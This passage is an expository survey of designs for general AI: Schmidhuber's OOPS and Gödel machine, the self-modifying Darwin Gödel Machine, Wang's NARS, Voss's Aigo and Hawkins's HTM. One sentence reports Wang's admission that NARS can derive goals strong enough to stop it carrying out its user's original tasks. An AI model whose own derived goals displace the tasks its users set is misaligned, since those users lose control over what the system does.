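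Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs are moved one at a time and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. The General Problem Solver could also solve this puzzle. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is over a billion for 30 discs. Earlier learning programs had managed at most five discs, and planning programs that search through possible moves tended to fail beyond 15. OOPS searches for a program that generates the moves, and that program can be very short. To move $n$ discs, the program moves the top $n - 1$ out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top by the same method.

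Without easier tasks to learn from, OOPS could not solve the Tower of Hanoi with more than three discs in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks before the 30 Hanoi tasks. The easier tasks were to write $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos, for every $n$ up to 30. They don't involve discs, but a program that solves them all neatly has to call itself, as a good Hanoi program does. OOPS had 73 basic instructions to combine and ran on a 1.5 GHz computer.

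| Time since the start | Result |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Solves the first ones-and-twos task |
| About 0.3 days | Finds a program for any number of ones and twos |
| Over 1 day | Solves Hanoi with one and two discs |
| About 3 days | Finds a program for any number of discs |
| About 4 days | Has completed all 60 tasks |

For the first five ones-and-twos tasks, OOPS kept lengthening a clumsy program. At the sixth, starting over was faster, and OOPS found a five-instruction program that works for every $n$. The final Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions in that earlier program, and the other seven solve the puzzle. Schmidhuber calculated that raising these probabilities made the solution about 1,000 times quicker to find, and that the search would otherwise have taken years.

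The experiment shows that a general search can learn from one kind of problem how to search for solutions to another. But Schmidhuber acknowledged giving OOPS a good deal of help. He supplied instructions for moving a disc and for swapping the roles of the pegs, raised the probabilities of the relevant instructions before each phase, and chose the training tasks. OOPS can't invent easier tasks for itself, and a badly chosen sequence of tasks can add more time than it saves.

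OOPS also doesn't plan for the future. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent may open one of two boxes each round. In round $n$, the left box contains $100n$ Swiss francs and the right box contains $2^n$. The left box is better for the first nine rounds, so a program that fits past results opens it again in round ten and gets 1,000 francs instead of 1,024. The Gödel machine maximises future reward, so Schmidhuber made OOPS a possible component of it rather than a rival.

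### "Ten lines of pseudocode"

Schmidhuber has stated a strong form of the single-mechanism view. In BCG's 2017 interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said he had believed since the 1970s and 1980s that the essence of intelligence would fit into "ten lines of pseudocode or something". Those lines, an informal outline of a program, would include everything needed to build a system that keeps improving itself. He thought researchers were "rather close to the final solution".

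He gave a reason a year later in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that the theoretically optimal methods and the ones that work best in practice, such as the neural networks his group developed for speech and other sequences, both take only a few lines. He expected the missing theory of practical optimality to be just as short. He also granted that such programs look short partly because they rely on centuries of mathematics, such as calculus and matrix multiplication.

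The length of a program depends on what its author can take for granted. OOPS is a simple idea, and Schmidhuber's working version took about a dozen pages of code, mostly comments. A Gödel machine would also need axioms describing a real computer and its surroundings, and he gave only samples because a full list would be tedious. Still, his claim is about the program the system starts with. The finished intelligence could be enormous, as long as the system wrote the rest itself. This is an extreme form of the sufficiency claim, since it leaves even the learning algorithm for the system to improve.

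He wrote with equal confidence in his two chapters in Goertzel and Pennachin's volume, calling the basic concepts of universal learning "irresistibly powerful and general and simple". He also guessed that the next radical change in computing would come by 2015, though he described the guess as naive and driven by wishful thinking. He was confident that the change, if it came, would involve universal learning algorithms and searches like the Gödel machine's.

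### Why proof was too much to ask

The first obstacle is that many good rewrites cannot be proved to be improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. A related result, Rice's theorem, rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs compute. Schmidhuber acknowledged that, on an extreme reading, this would mean the machine could prove only trivial improvements. He replied that Rice's theorem deals with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine operates for a limited time and encounters a limited number of events.

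Schmidhuber's reply shows that useful proofs may exist, but not that they are easy to find. It is fairly easy to prove that a faster subroutine saves time, but much harder to prove that a new vision program will recognise more faces, because the axioms would have to describe the faces it will encounter. He also argued that if a rewrite has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, since programmers often improve software by trying a change and seeing whether it helps.

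The time needed for the search is an even bigger obstacle. If the proof searcher had 73 equally likely instructions, as OOPS does, a particular proof technique of ten instructions would have a probability of about one in 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. At a billion steps per second, the search would take about 136 years to give that technique a single step of running time. For a technique of 20 instructions, it would take about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> years. The guarantee of efficiency still holds because this delay counts as a constant, which does not grow with the difficulty of the task.

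Faster computers would help surprisingly little. Schmidhuber estimated that a version of OOPS running at the limits of physics on a computer with the mass of the Sun might discover an extra 200 bits of program in a minute. But it would fail for centuries on problems that needed an extra 300 bits, about the information in 37 characters of text. A good starting bias or well-chosen earlier tasks can reduce how much of the program the search has to find, but supplying them is then much of the work.

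Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that universal solvers are the best choice for almost all problems, because almost all problems are enormous, but that the problems people care about are small enough that proof search would take up most of the computation. For these, his group used neural networks that improve by small local adjustments, a method that is not universal.

### Testing instead of proof

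In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms. Most researchers were trying to discover the components of intelligence one by one and fit them together later. Clune thought it might be faster to build a process that produces general AI by itself, by searching for network designs, learning algorithms, and training environments. His precedent was biological evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence through vast trial and error. On this view, the compact mechanism is the process that creates an intelligence, which can itself be as messy as a brain.

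Clune also helped create a system that applies trial and error to the Gödel machine. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) judged that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For instance, giving a coding program an extra testing tool sounds helpful but may make it perform worse. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a large language model to write and edit software. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

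1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the resulting agent on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code.
4. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

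Zhang and colleagues kept weaker agents because they can lead to better ones. This departs sharply from Schmidhuber's design, which accepts a rewrite only with proof of a gain. In one run, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the first one on two benchmarks. SWE-bench uses tasks from real Python projects, and Polyglot uses exercises in several programming languages. The agents in the second and third rows evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers then replaced with a different model.

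| Benchmark | Language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The agents made sensible engineering changes, such as learning to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to attempt a task several times and choose the best answer. Two comparisons suggest that the design matters. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the modifications. When the system kept only the latest agent, a bad rewrite made later improvements harder.

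These are real gains from self-modification, but the agents changed only the code around the language model, not the model itself or the procedure for choosing parents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The design also assumes that an agent with a better coding score is better at improving itself. This is plausible because self-improvement here is also programming work, but the scores don't measure it directly.

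The Darwin Gödel Machine is a poor test of Schmidhuber's ten lines. Its outer loop is short enough to fit the description, but most of its ability comes from a language model that had already learned from a huge amount of text. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) similarly dates the first feasible versions of the Gödel machine to the arrival of powerful language-model agents.

Hyperagents (2026), one of several successors, can also edit the procedure that produces its modifications, and it improved in more than one domain. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) applies what it calls comparative evolution to coding agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) changes how parents are chosen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the machine judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, since an agent with a modest score may have excellent descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*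 (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate Schmidhuber's original machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has already produced and tested.

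## Pei Wang's reasoning system and Peter Voss's learning engine

Hutter and Schmidhuber described ideal learners first and dealt with computing time afterwards, whereas Pei Wang and Peter Voss designed for ordinary computers from the beginning. Wang thought a single logic could cover most of what a mind does, and Voss thought a small set of learning abilities could. Each has spent more than 20 years building an engine around his idea.

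### Wang's definition of intelligence

Wang began work on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, at Peking University in 1983. Wang (1995), in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, his doctoral thesis, defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system in this sense works under three conditions:

- It is finite, with a fixed amount of processing power and memory.
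- It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and each has some time limit.
- It is open, which means that it accepts any information or question it can represent, even if this contradicts what it already believes.

AIXI fails the first two conditions because it assumes unlimited compute. Many ordinary programs fail too, since their designers assume the programs will always have the information and time they need. Wang calls such programs unintelligent in his chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's volume, but doesn't mean this as a criticism. A reliable unintelligent program is better for adding two numbers than an intelligent one that might get the sum wrong.

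This definition led Wang to set forms of reasoning as the milestones for his system. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a language for programming NARS agents, lists nine levels of his logic, from simple statements about categories to plans, goals and self-monitoring. Wang did not aim to imitate people or to beat them at difficult tasks. He argued that if "difficult" means difficult for people, a database program is already intelligent, and if it means difficult for computers, intelligence is whatever no program has done yet.

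Unlike conventional reasoning systems, NARS has no axioms to treat as permanently true, so new evidence can change any of its beliefs. Its rules of inference, however, stay fixed. Wang thought complete self-modification, of the kind Schmidhuber wanted, was an illusion, because some fixed rule always has to control the changes.

### How NARS weighs evidence

NARS attaches two numbers to every belief. The course notes *NARS as an AGI* define them like this:

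$$f = \frac{w^+}{w} \qquad\qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

- $w^+$ is the amount of positive evidence, and $w$ is the total amount of evidence, positive and negative.
- $f$ is the frequency, the share of the evidence that is positive.
- $k$ is a constant, normally 1, that sets how much future evidence to consider.
- $c$ is the confidence. It compares the evidence the system has now with what it will have after $k$ more observations.

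Suppose NARS is learning whether swans are white. A white swan is positive evidence, a black swan is negative evidence, and a white duck is not evidence. The system sees four swans, three of them white, and later a separate group of six, five of them white. Wang's revision rule adds the evidence together, for a total of eight white swans out of ten.

| Evidence | Frequency | Confidence | Possible frequency after one more swan |
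|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 white | 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 5 of 6 white | 0.83 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| Pooled: 8 of 10 white | 0.80 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 0.73 to 0.82 |

As the last column shows, one more swan can move the first belief a long way but can hardly move the pooled one. Confidence measures this resistance to new evidence, not the probability that a belief is true, so NARS can be highly confident that something is false. The rule only works if the two groups have no swans in common, since otherwise it would count the same bird twice.

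The system can now use the pooled belief in a deduction. Someone tells it that a bird called Sam is a swan, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. Wang's deduction rule combines the two beliefs:

$$f = f_1 f_2 \qquad\qquad c = f_1 f_2 c_1 c_2$$

The conclusion that Sam is white has a frequency of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and a confidence of 0.8 × 1 × 0.91 × 0.9, or about 0.65. This confidence is lower than that of either belief behind the conclusion, and it falls further with each step in a chain of deductions.

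Wang derived such formulas by working out what each rule should do when every value is 0 or 1, then extending the result to values in between. He multiplied the numbers to represent "and". Taking the smaller number would give the same results when every value is 0 or 1, so the exact confidence values are partly a design choice.

The swan example also simplifies what counts as evidence. In Wang's full definition, shared properties count as well as shared examples, so if swans have the properties of birds, this supports the statement that swans are birds. This is one reason a frequency is not an ordinary probability.

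### One logic for reasoning and learning

Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, argues that reasoning and learning are the same process, though AI researchers usually treat them as separate problems and give each its own technique. "Reasoning" describes how a single step of the process gets from premises to a conclusion, while "learning" describes how many steps together change the system's memory.

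His example concerns a bird called Tweety. Every fact the system receives has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Birds are animals. Robins are birds. | Robins are animals. | 0.81 |
| Induction | Tweety is a robin. Tweety is yellow. | Robins are yellow. | 0.45 |
| Abduction | Goldfinches are yellow. Tweety is yellow. | Tweety is a goldfinch. | 0.45 |

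Induction generalises from a case, and abduction proposes an explanation for one. Both can easily go wrong, as they do here, so Wang's rules count each such step as at most one observation. With $k = 1$, a single step can never give a confidence above 0.5. But evidence accumulates, so by the same formulas a second yellow robin would raise the confidence that robins are yellow to 0.62, and ten in all to 0.89.

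Next, the system receives the claim that Tweety is not an animal. NARS had already inferred that Tweety is one, with a confidence of 0.73, but the new claim has a confidence of 0.9. Pooling the evidence reduces the frequency of "Tweety is an animal" from 1 to 0.23. Further steps then weaken the original facts, and the frequency of "birds are animals" falls to 0.93. The system has learned without a separate learning algorithm or training phase.

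The philosopher David Hume objected that induction cannot prove anything about future cases from past ones. Wang accepts this, and a conclusion in NARS summarises the evidence so far without guaranteeing that it will hold in future. The system still acts as if the future will resemble the past, so Wang has moved that assumption from the logic into the definition of adaptation.

NARS also does not use prior probabilities, such as how common yellow things are in general. Wang's reason is that a system with insufficient knowledge often has no basis for them. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) compares NARS with PLN, a logic based on probability, and describes statistical induction without prior probabilities as a significant challenge. It also reports that the two logics often give similar results when the priors are very uncertain.

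### How NARS divides its time

Because NARS never has time to consider everything, it needs a way to choose what to think about. It stores its beliefs and tasks under concepts, such as "swan", and gives every item a priority. A task can be a fact to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. The system repeats one short cycle:

1. It picks a concept at random, with a better chance for those of higher priority.
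2. It picks a task and a belief stored under that concept in the same way.
3. It applies whichever rules fit the pair.
4. It stores the results and adjusts the priorities. A belief that helped to answer a question gains priority, and the question loses some because it is now less urgent.

When memory is full, NARS deletes the items with the lowest priority. It reports the best answer it has found so far and keeps looking for a better one until other tasks displace the question. It may answer the same question differently the next day, depending on what else it has been working on.

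This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it makes the system hard to rely on. NARS derives new goals from the ones its user sets, and Wang acknowledged that the derived goals can become strong enough to stop it from carrying out the original tasks. He also saw this independence as a source of creativity.

### Voss's case for animal-level learning first

Voss started from the senses instead of logic. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), he defined general intelligence as the set of basic skills that lets a system learn anything, at least in principle. He accepted that this generality would reduce performance. He wrote that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it able to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases.

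He listed what any such system would need:

- senses, a memory and some means of acting on its surroundings
- learning that continues while the system is in use, with or without a teacher
- the ability to recognise patterns in time as well as still ones, even when the data are noisy or incomplete
- control over what it pays attention to, because the world offers more detail than it can process
- concepts that it forms from its own experience
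- control over its own settings, such as how fast it learns and how much it explores.

Voss wanted his system to reach the level of an animal before attempting language or formal logic. He thought words get their meaning from things a system has sensed, and he doubted that the concepts of cats and dogs would mean anything to a computer if programmers merely typed in facts about them. He also argued that people differ little from other higher animals in their genes, and that human intelligence evolved quickly once apes existed. He concluded that abstract thought needs only modest additions to an animal's mind, and that the main challenge was to match the learning of a young child or an ape.

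The second argument is weaker than it looks, because small genetic changes can have large effects, and a change that evolved quickly may still be hard for an engineer to find. Voss himself called it controversial to say that language and logic need no further basic functions.

Voss did not want to copy the brain, since engineers had built aeroplanes without copying birds' flapping wings. He also saw no need for robots. Helen Keller was deaf and blind and Stephen Hawking was almost completely paralysed, so high intelligence evidently does not require full senses or movement. He thought a simple two-dimensional world on a screen would be enough for early work.

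### The engine and its tests

Voss's company, Adaptive A.I., built the engine in three parts. "Probes" connect it to cameras, sounds, data and the objects it can move. A control system runs the cycle and adjusts the settings. A single network at the centre holds everything the engine has learned.

When a probe detects something, it turns the features into a list of numbers, such as size, colour and speed. The engine compares the list with the patterns in its network. If one is close enough, within a tolerance that changes with experience, the engine merges the two. Otherwise it can store a new pattern. Links between patterns record which things occur together or one after another, and activating one pattern makes related ones easier to recognise. The engine learns actions by random exploration or from a trainer, and feedback strengthens or weakens the link between a situation and an action.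 It also deletes patterns that turn out not to matter.

The prototype ran on one ordinary PC and could process several complex patterns per second against more than a million stored features. Voss kept some of the algorithms secret for commercial reasons, so other researchers could not rebuild the engine from his description.

He proposed three initial tests, all in simulated worlds:

| Test | What the engine has to learn |
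|---|---|
| Security monitor | What a building normally looks like, which disturbances are minor, and when to look more closely. Anything unfamiliar should raise the alarm. |
| Sight assistant | The names of at least 100 objects, and spoken commands for moving a simulated eye. |
| Maze explorer | Which objects help and which do harm, how to reach hidden rewards, and tricks like those people teach dogs. |

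Voss conceded that other programs had done all these things many times. He wanted one engine to do them without being programmed for each task: "It is not what is being done, but how it is done." This is a fair test of his idea, because a specialised program could do better on every task and still fail the test, but the essay contains no scores.

Voss expected the engine to improve its own design once it had learned enough to understand it. This recursive self-improvement would begin only after a long period of learning, whereas the Gödel machine searches from the start for ways to rewrite itself.

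Voss thought that researchers had largely abandoned this route without properly trying it. He blamed the sceptics and specialists in his mock calculation, and also the controversy over IQ, which had made general intelligence an unpopular subject. He said that some people had tried and failed when they were young, and that others were afraid of succeeding. He also warned that commercial considerations could divert the few serious projects from their goal.

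### What the two engines had done by 2026

NARS is still a research system, with open-source versions available. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang lists applications including medical diagnosis, detection of unusual events in a city for the technology company Cisco, and collision warnings for drivers in a project with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

NARS has also served as a theory of human reasoning. In *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition*, Kilic and Wang apply it to well-known experiments in which people seem to break the rules of logic or probability. In the Linda problem, for example, many people judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Kilic and Wang think a mind that evolved with limited knowledge and resources shouldn't be judged by the standard rules. Their argument supports Wang's account of thinking, but it doesn't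 show that NARS can do much.

In the most recent large exercise, *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) paired 1,000 reasoning problems in English with programs for NARS. The hardest problems need six to nine steps. A version of NARS runs for 20 cycles before it receives each question, and the frequency of its answer determines whether the result counts as true, false or uncertain. Gabriel and Wang kept only the problems for which NARS gave the correct result, so the collection can't be used to measure how often NARS is right. Some translations also change the meaning, as when "if A, then B or C" becomes two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". Gabriel and Wang present the set mainly as a way to train and test language models that translate English into a form NARS can use.

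According to The Atlas Society's profile *peter voss*, Voss sold an early version of his engine as SmartAction and then developed its successor, Aigo, which has replaced thousands of call-centre agents. The florist 1-800-Flowers is a customer, according to Intel's podcast InTechnology. Commercial use is evidence that the engine can hold useful conversations, but customer service is a narrow setting.

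Voss and the computer scientist Mlađan Jovanović tested Aigo in August 2023 against two language models of the time. They gave each system 419 simple statements and then asked 737 questions about them, as they report in *Concepts is All You Need* (2023). Some statements corrected earlier ones, such as a change of mind about which pets Tina wants. Aigo began with only a few thousand general concepts.

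| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Aigo | 88.89% |
| Claude 2 | 35.33% |
| GPT-4, with a short memory for text | Under 1% |

The test shows that Aigo could absorb new facts and keep them up to date, which Voss had always considered essential. It measured little else, and both rival systems are long obsolete. Voss and Jovanović themselves recommend that outsiders design such tests, because developers may choose tasks that suit their own system.

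Aigo had also moved far from the 2002 plan. Early prototypes had vision, hearing and touch in a simulated world, but the commercial versions handled only speech and text. Voss and Jovanović acknowledge that the 2023 system no longer took other input and relied on rules and functions that programmers had written by hand. They planned to restore the senses and replace the rules with learned concepts. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), which announced a talk by Voss that February, still described the engine as being upgraded to human-level intelligence.

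### How far each engine is a single mechanism

Wang comes closer to the single-mechanism view than Voss does. He wants one process to carry out all the main functions of a mind, and has tried to bring perception and emotion into it. But the process has many rules of inference and a separate method for allocating attention. Goertzel and Pennachin considered even this design partly integrative because it left room for specialised modules for perception and action. Wang describes his team's applications as hybrids that add other techniques to NARS.

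Voss always allowed for several basic components, though he wanted them to share one network. Goertzel and Pennachin describe his engine as a combination of learning algorithms that others had already used separately. The hand-written rules in Aigo are a larger departure, since they supply abilities that the core should have learned.

### Why the authors think poor results are no refutation

Neither engine has shown broad competence. Wang replies that he defines intelligence as the ability to adapt, so an intelligent system may have no useful skills if it has not had the right experience. In his online introduction to the field, he writes that AGI on this view "can try to solve all representable problems", which is a much weaker claim than that it can solve them. He also warns that people often credit a system with an ability after seeing only one example of it.

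The distinction between intelligence and skill is a good one, but results are still needed. A system that adapts well should become competent in one field after another as it gains experience. NARS has worked in several fields, but separate demonstrations with different helpers are weak evidence that it can do this.

Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, argue that an early general system is bound to do badly on existing benchmarks, which reward specialised skill. Developers who chase a good score fall into what Voss and Jovanović call the "Narrow AI trap" and solve the problem with their own intelligence instead of building it into the machine. The two also blame a lack of money and of sound theories. They doubted that language models offered a way forward, because the models learn almost everything before release, don't keep learning from use and, in their view, can't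 reason robustly. The models' reasoning has improved enormously since the paper appeared.

The argument about benchmarks was reasonable for a prototype in 2002. It is less convincing after two decades of development, especially since Voss had already designed tests that avoid the problem by measuring what one engine can learn without new programming. Lack of money may well have slowed the work, but it would have slowed work on a mistaken design just as much, so it isn't evidence that the design was right.

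## Jeff Hawkins's model of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, who made his fortune with the Palm handheld computer, thought the brain was the only sensible place to start, whereas Voss saw no need to copy it. Hawkins studied the neocortex, or cortex for short, a sheet of cells about the size of a napkin that forms the outer layer of the human brain. He explained in The Register's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014) that he wanted to understand the cortex well enough to build other things that worked the same way, not to simulate it cell by cell.

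Hawkins had trouble finding anywhere to do this. MIT turned him down as a student of AI because he wanted to study brains. Berkeley admitted him to its biophysics programme in 1986 but had no place for a student who wanted to work on a theory of the whole brain, so he spent almost two years reading neuroscience in its libraries. He later paid for the research himself with money from Palm. He founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002. In 2004 he published *On Intelligence*, which *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026) describes as the institute's manifesto. In 2005 he started a company, Numenta, with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to turn his theory into software.

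### The argument of *On Intelligence*

Hawkins argued that the cortex is a memory that constantly predicts what will happen next. Nearly everything the senses deliver is a pattern that changes over time. This is true of speech and music, and also of touch, since a person has to move a hand over an object to learn its shape. The cortex stores these patterns as sequences. When the start of a stored sequence recurs, the cortex recalls the rest as a prediction.

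The regions of the cortex form a hierarchy. When a region recognises a sequence, it passes a name for that sequence up to the next region, which learns sequences of names. Each region also passes up whatever it failed to predict. With a familiar song, for example, a low region might follow the notes, a higher one the phrases, and one higher still the whole song. While the notes match the predictions, the top region receives nothing unexpected. A wrong note is passed up as a surprise, and if the surprises continue, a higher region may identify the music as a different song.

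Hawkins believed that the cortex uses one algorithm for sight, hearing, touch and movement. He took the idea from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who had pointed out how similar the tissue looks across the cortex. If Hawkins was right, anyone who worked out what one small piece of cortex does would understand the core of general intelligence.

Hawkins also held that brains and computers work on completely different principles. *Review of "On Intelligence"* (2005) agrees with him that AI lacked a basic framework of ideas, but says he did not substantiate his claims about why computers could not be intelligent.

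### How Hierarchical Temporal Memory works

*Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2015) describes the mature form of Numenta's software, Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), which is based on the structure of real neurons. A neuron in the cortex receives signals through thousands of connections called synapses, most of which lie on branches far from the cell body. When eight to twenty neighbouring synapses on one of these branches become active together, they bring the cell closer to firing but do not usually make it fire. Hawkins and Ahmad interpret this state as a prediction that the cell is about to become active.

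The network represents each input with a sparse code, in which only a few units are active. It has 2,048 columns, each a small group of cells that respond to the same input, and any input activates 40 of them. Two random inputs share less than one active column on average, so the network rarely confuses them.

Sparse codes also let a cell recognise a large pattern from a small sample. Suppose there are $n$ cells, of which $a$ are active, and a branch has $s$ synapses and responds when at least $\theta$ of them are active. The chance that it responds to a random pattern by mistake is:

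$$\frac{\sum_{b=\theta}^{s} \binom{s}{b}\binom{n-s}{a-b}}{\binom{n}{a}}$$

With 2,000 of 200,000 cells active, a branch that needs all 10 of its synapses has about a 10<sup>-20</sup> chance of a mistake. If the branch has 20 synapses and needs only 10 of them, it can recognise its pattern even when half the cells have changed. The chance of a mistake rises to about 10<sup>-15</sup> by this formula (the paper prints 10<sup>-18</sup>, apparently a slip), which is still negligible.

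Each column contains 32 cells. The active columns represent the input, and the active cells within them represent what came before it. With one active cell in each of 40 columns, the model can represent the same input in 32<sup>40</sup> (about 10<sup>60</sup>) ways, each for a different context.

At every step, the network does the following:

1. It activates the 40 columns that best match the new input.
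2. In each of these columns, any cell that had predicted the input fires first and silences its neighbours. If no cell had predicted it, all 32 fire.
3. Every cell checks its branches for patterns it knows among the cells now active. If it finds one, it enters the predictive state.
4. The network adjusts its synapses.

An expected input therefore activates about 40 cells, and a completely unexpected one activates 40 × 32 = 1,280.

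For the fourth step, each synapse has a "permanence" between 0 and 1 and works only when this is above a threshold. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015) tested a version with a threshold of 0.5 in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*. When a prediction is correct, the synapses that contributed to it gain 0.1 in permanence. When an input is unexpected, one cell in each active column grows new synapses, with a permanence of 0.21, to cells that were active a moment earlier. Three repetitions raise them to 0.51, where they begin to work, so a pattern that appears only once has no lasting effect on the predictions.

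### One sequence through the network

Hawkins and Ahmad use two sequences, ABCD and XBCY. To predict what follows C, the network has to remember whether the sequence began with A or X, because B and C are the same in both.

The first time the network meets ABCD, it predicts nothing, and all 1,280 cells in each letter's columns fire. It picks one cell in each of B's columns to stand for "B after A", which we can call B′, and connects these cells to the ones that were active for A. It does the same for C and D. When XBCY arrives, B follows X, so over several repetitions other cells in the same columns come to stand for "B after X", or B″. After learning, the network behaves like this:

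| Input so far | Active cells for the last letter | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | All cells in A's columns | B′ |
| A, B | B′ | C′ |
| A, B, C | C′ | D |
| X, B, C | C″ | Y |
| B, C, with no first letter | C′ and C″ | D and Y |

In the last row, B arrives without context, so every cell in its columns fires, including B′ and B″. These predict both versions of C, so both endings remain possible until a letter arrives that fits only one of them.

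If Y follows A, B, C when the network had predicted D, all the cells in Y's columns fire, and this burst of activity is the surprise signal. If Y keeps appearing there, the network learns the new ending without a separate training phase.

A network of this size can store roughly 320,000 such transitions if each cell recognises 200 patterns. Despite its name, the version that Cui and colleagues tested had no hierarchy. It modelled a single region without feedback from higher ones, so the tests did not address the book's idea that a region passes unexpected input up to higher regions.

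### How well it worked

Hawkins and Ahmad first ran the HTM network on a stream that mixed random items with repeated sequences of six items. The best possible accuracy was 50%, because no model could predict the random items. The network reached 50%, while a version with one cell per column, which could not track context, stopped at about 33%. Disabling up to 40% of the network's cells made little difference.

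Cui and colleagues then compared HTM with several ordinary methods. The strongest of these was long short-term memory (LSTM), the standard neural network for sequences at the time, which Schmidhuber had helped invent in 1997.

| Test on artificial sequences | HTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| One correct ending | Perfect after seeing each item once | Perfect after many passes over stored data |
| Four possible endings | Perfect | Inaccurate |
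| Recovery after a change of endings | Fast | Fast if it learned item by item, slow if it retrained in batches |
| Loss of 30% of the cells | No effect | Large drop |
| Random errors inside the sequences during training | About 50% | Slightly better |
| Learning an artificial grammar | 98.4% | 100% |

As a practical test, the researchers predicted demand for taxis in New York two and a half hours ahead. HTM and LSTM were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat the other methods. They then altered the data, cutting weekday morning traffic by 20% and raising late-evening traffic by 20%. HTM's errors fell back within about two weeks, but LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

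These are respectable results for a design taken from biology, especially since HTM used the same settings throughout, while the researchers tuned the LSTM by hand for the taxi data. But the comparison was small. The LSTM had 20 memory cells and HTM had 65,536 much simpler ones, and Cui and colleagues suggested that an LSTM might handle several endings better if it used sparse codes too. They had tested HTM only on simple streams of symbols or numbers and did not know whether it would work on speech or video.

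Numenta's main use for HTM was anomaly detection, or spotting unusual behaviour in a stream of data. Hawkins compared it to hearing a musician play for several days and then noticing a change of style. The detector looks for periods when the network's predictions fail more often than usual. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, a test for such systems. The benchmark has 58 data streams with over 350,000 records and gives extra credit for early warnings.

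*Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016) reports that HTM scored 65.3 on this benchmark, where 100 is perfect. It scored 58.6 when false alarms counted more heavily and 69.4 when missed anomalies did. In one case, HTM detected a subtle change three hours before rival detectors from Twitter and the online marketplace Etsy. In another, it was the only detector that flagged a warning sign before a catastrophic failure. HTM was useful for this task, though Numenta had designed both the detector and the benchmark.

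The company sold the technology as Grok, a product that monitored servers on Amazon's cloud for faults. It had also used HTM to predict energy use and the volume of stock trading. The Register found nothing valuable that HTM could do and other methods could not. Researchers outside the company have continued to develop the software. *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025) addresses one of HTM's drawbacks, the large number of connections the network needs to distinguish so many contexts.

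### The "thousand brains" theory

Hawkins later changed his account of what the repeated unit of the cortex does. In HTM, a patch of cortex learns which input follows which. In the newer theory, each cortical column, a thin cylinder of tissue running through the cortex, learns models of complete objects. These columns are much larger than the groups of cells in HTM. In the talk *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, Hawkins proposed that every column determines where on an object its input comes from, in the same way that other brain cells track an animal's position in a room.

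Suppose a person reaches into a dark cupboard and touches a mug. One fingertip feels a curved surface, which could belong to a mug, a bottle or a tin. When the finger moves and finds a handle, the column that receives its signals can rule out the bottle and the tin. If several fingers touch the mug at once, their columns can compare candidates and may agree without any movement. The cortex thus contains thousands of models of the same mug, which is why the theory is called the Thousand Brains Theory.

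Numenta began building software based on this theory in 2021. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the design of the system, called Monty. Monty consists of "learning modules", each of which acts as a column. A sensor, such as a camera that sees only a small patch at a time, sends a module what it detects and where. The module compares this with its stored models, exchanges votes with other modules, and can direct where the sensor moves next. The paper presents the approach as a complement to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

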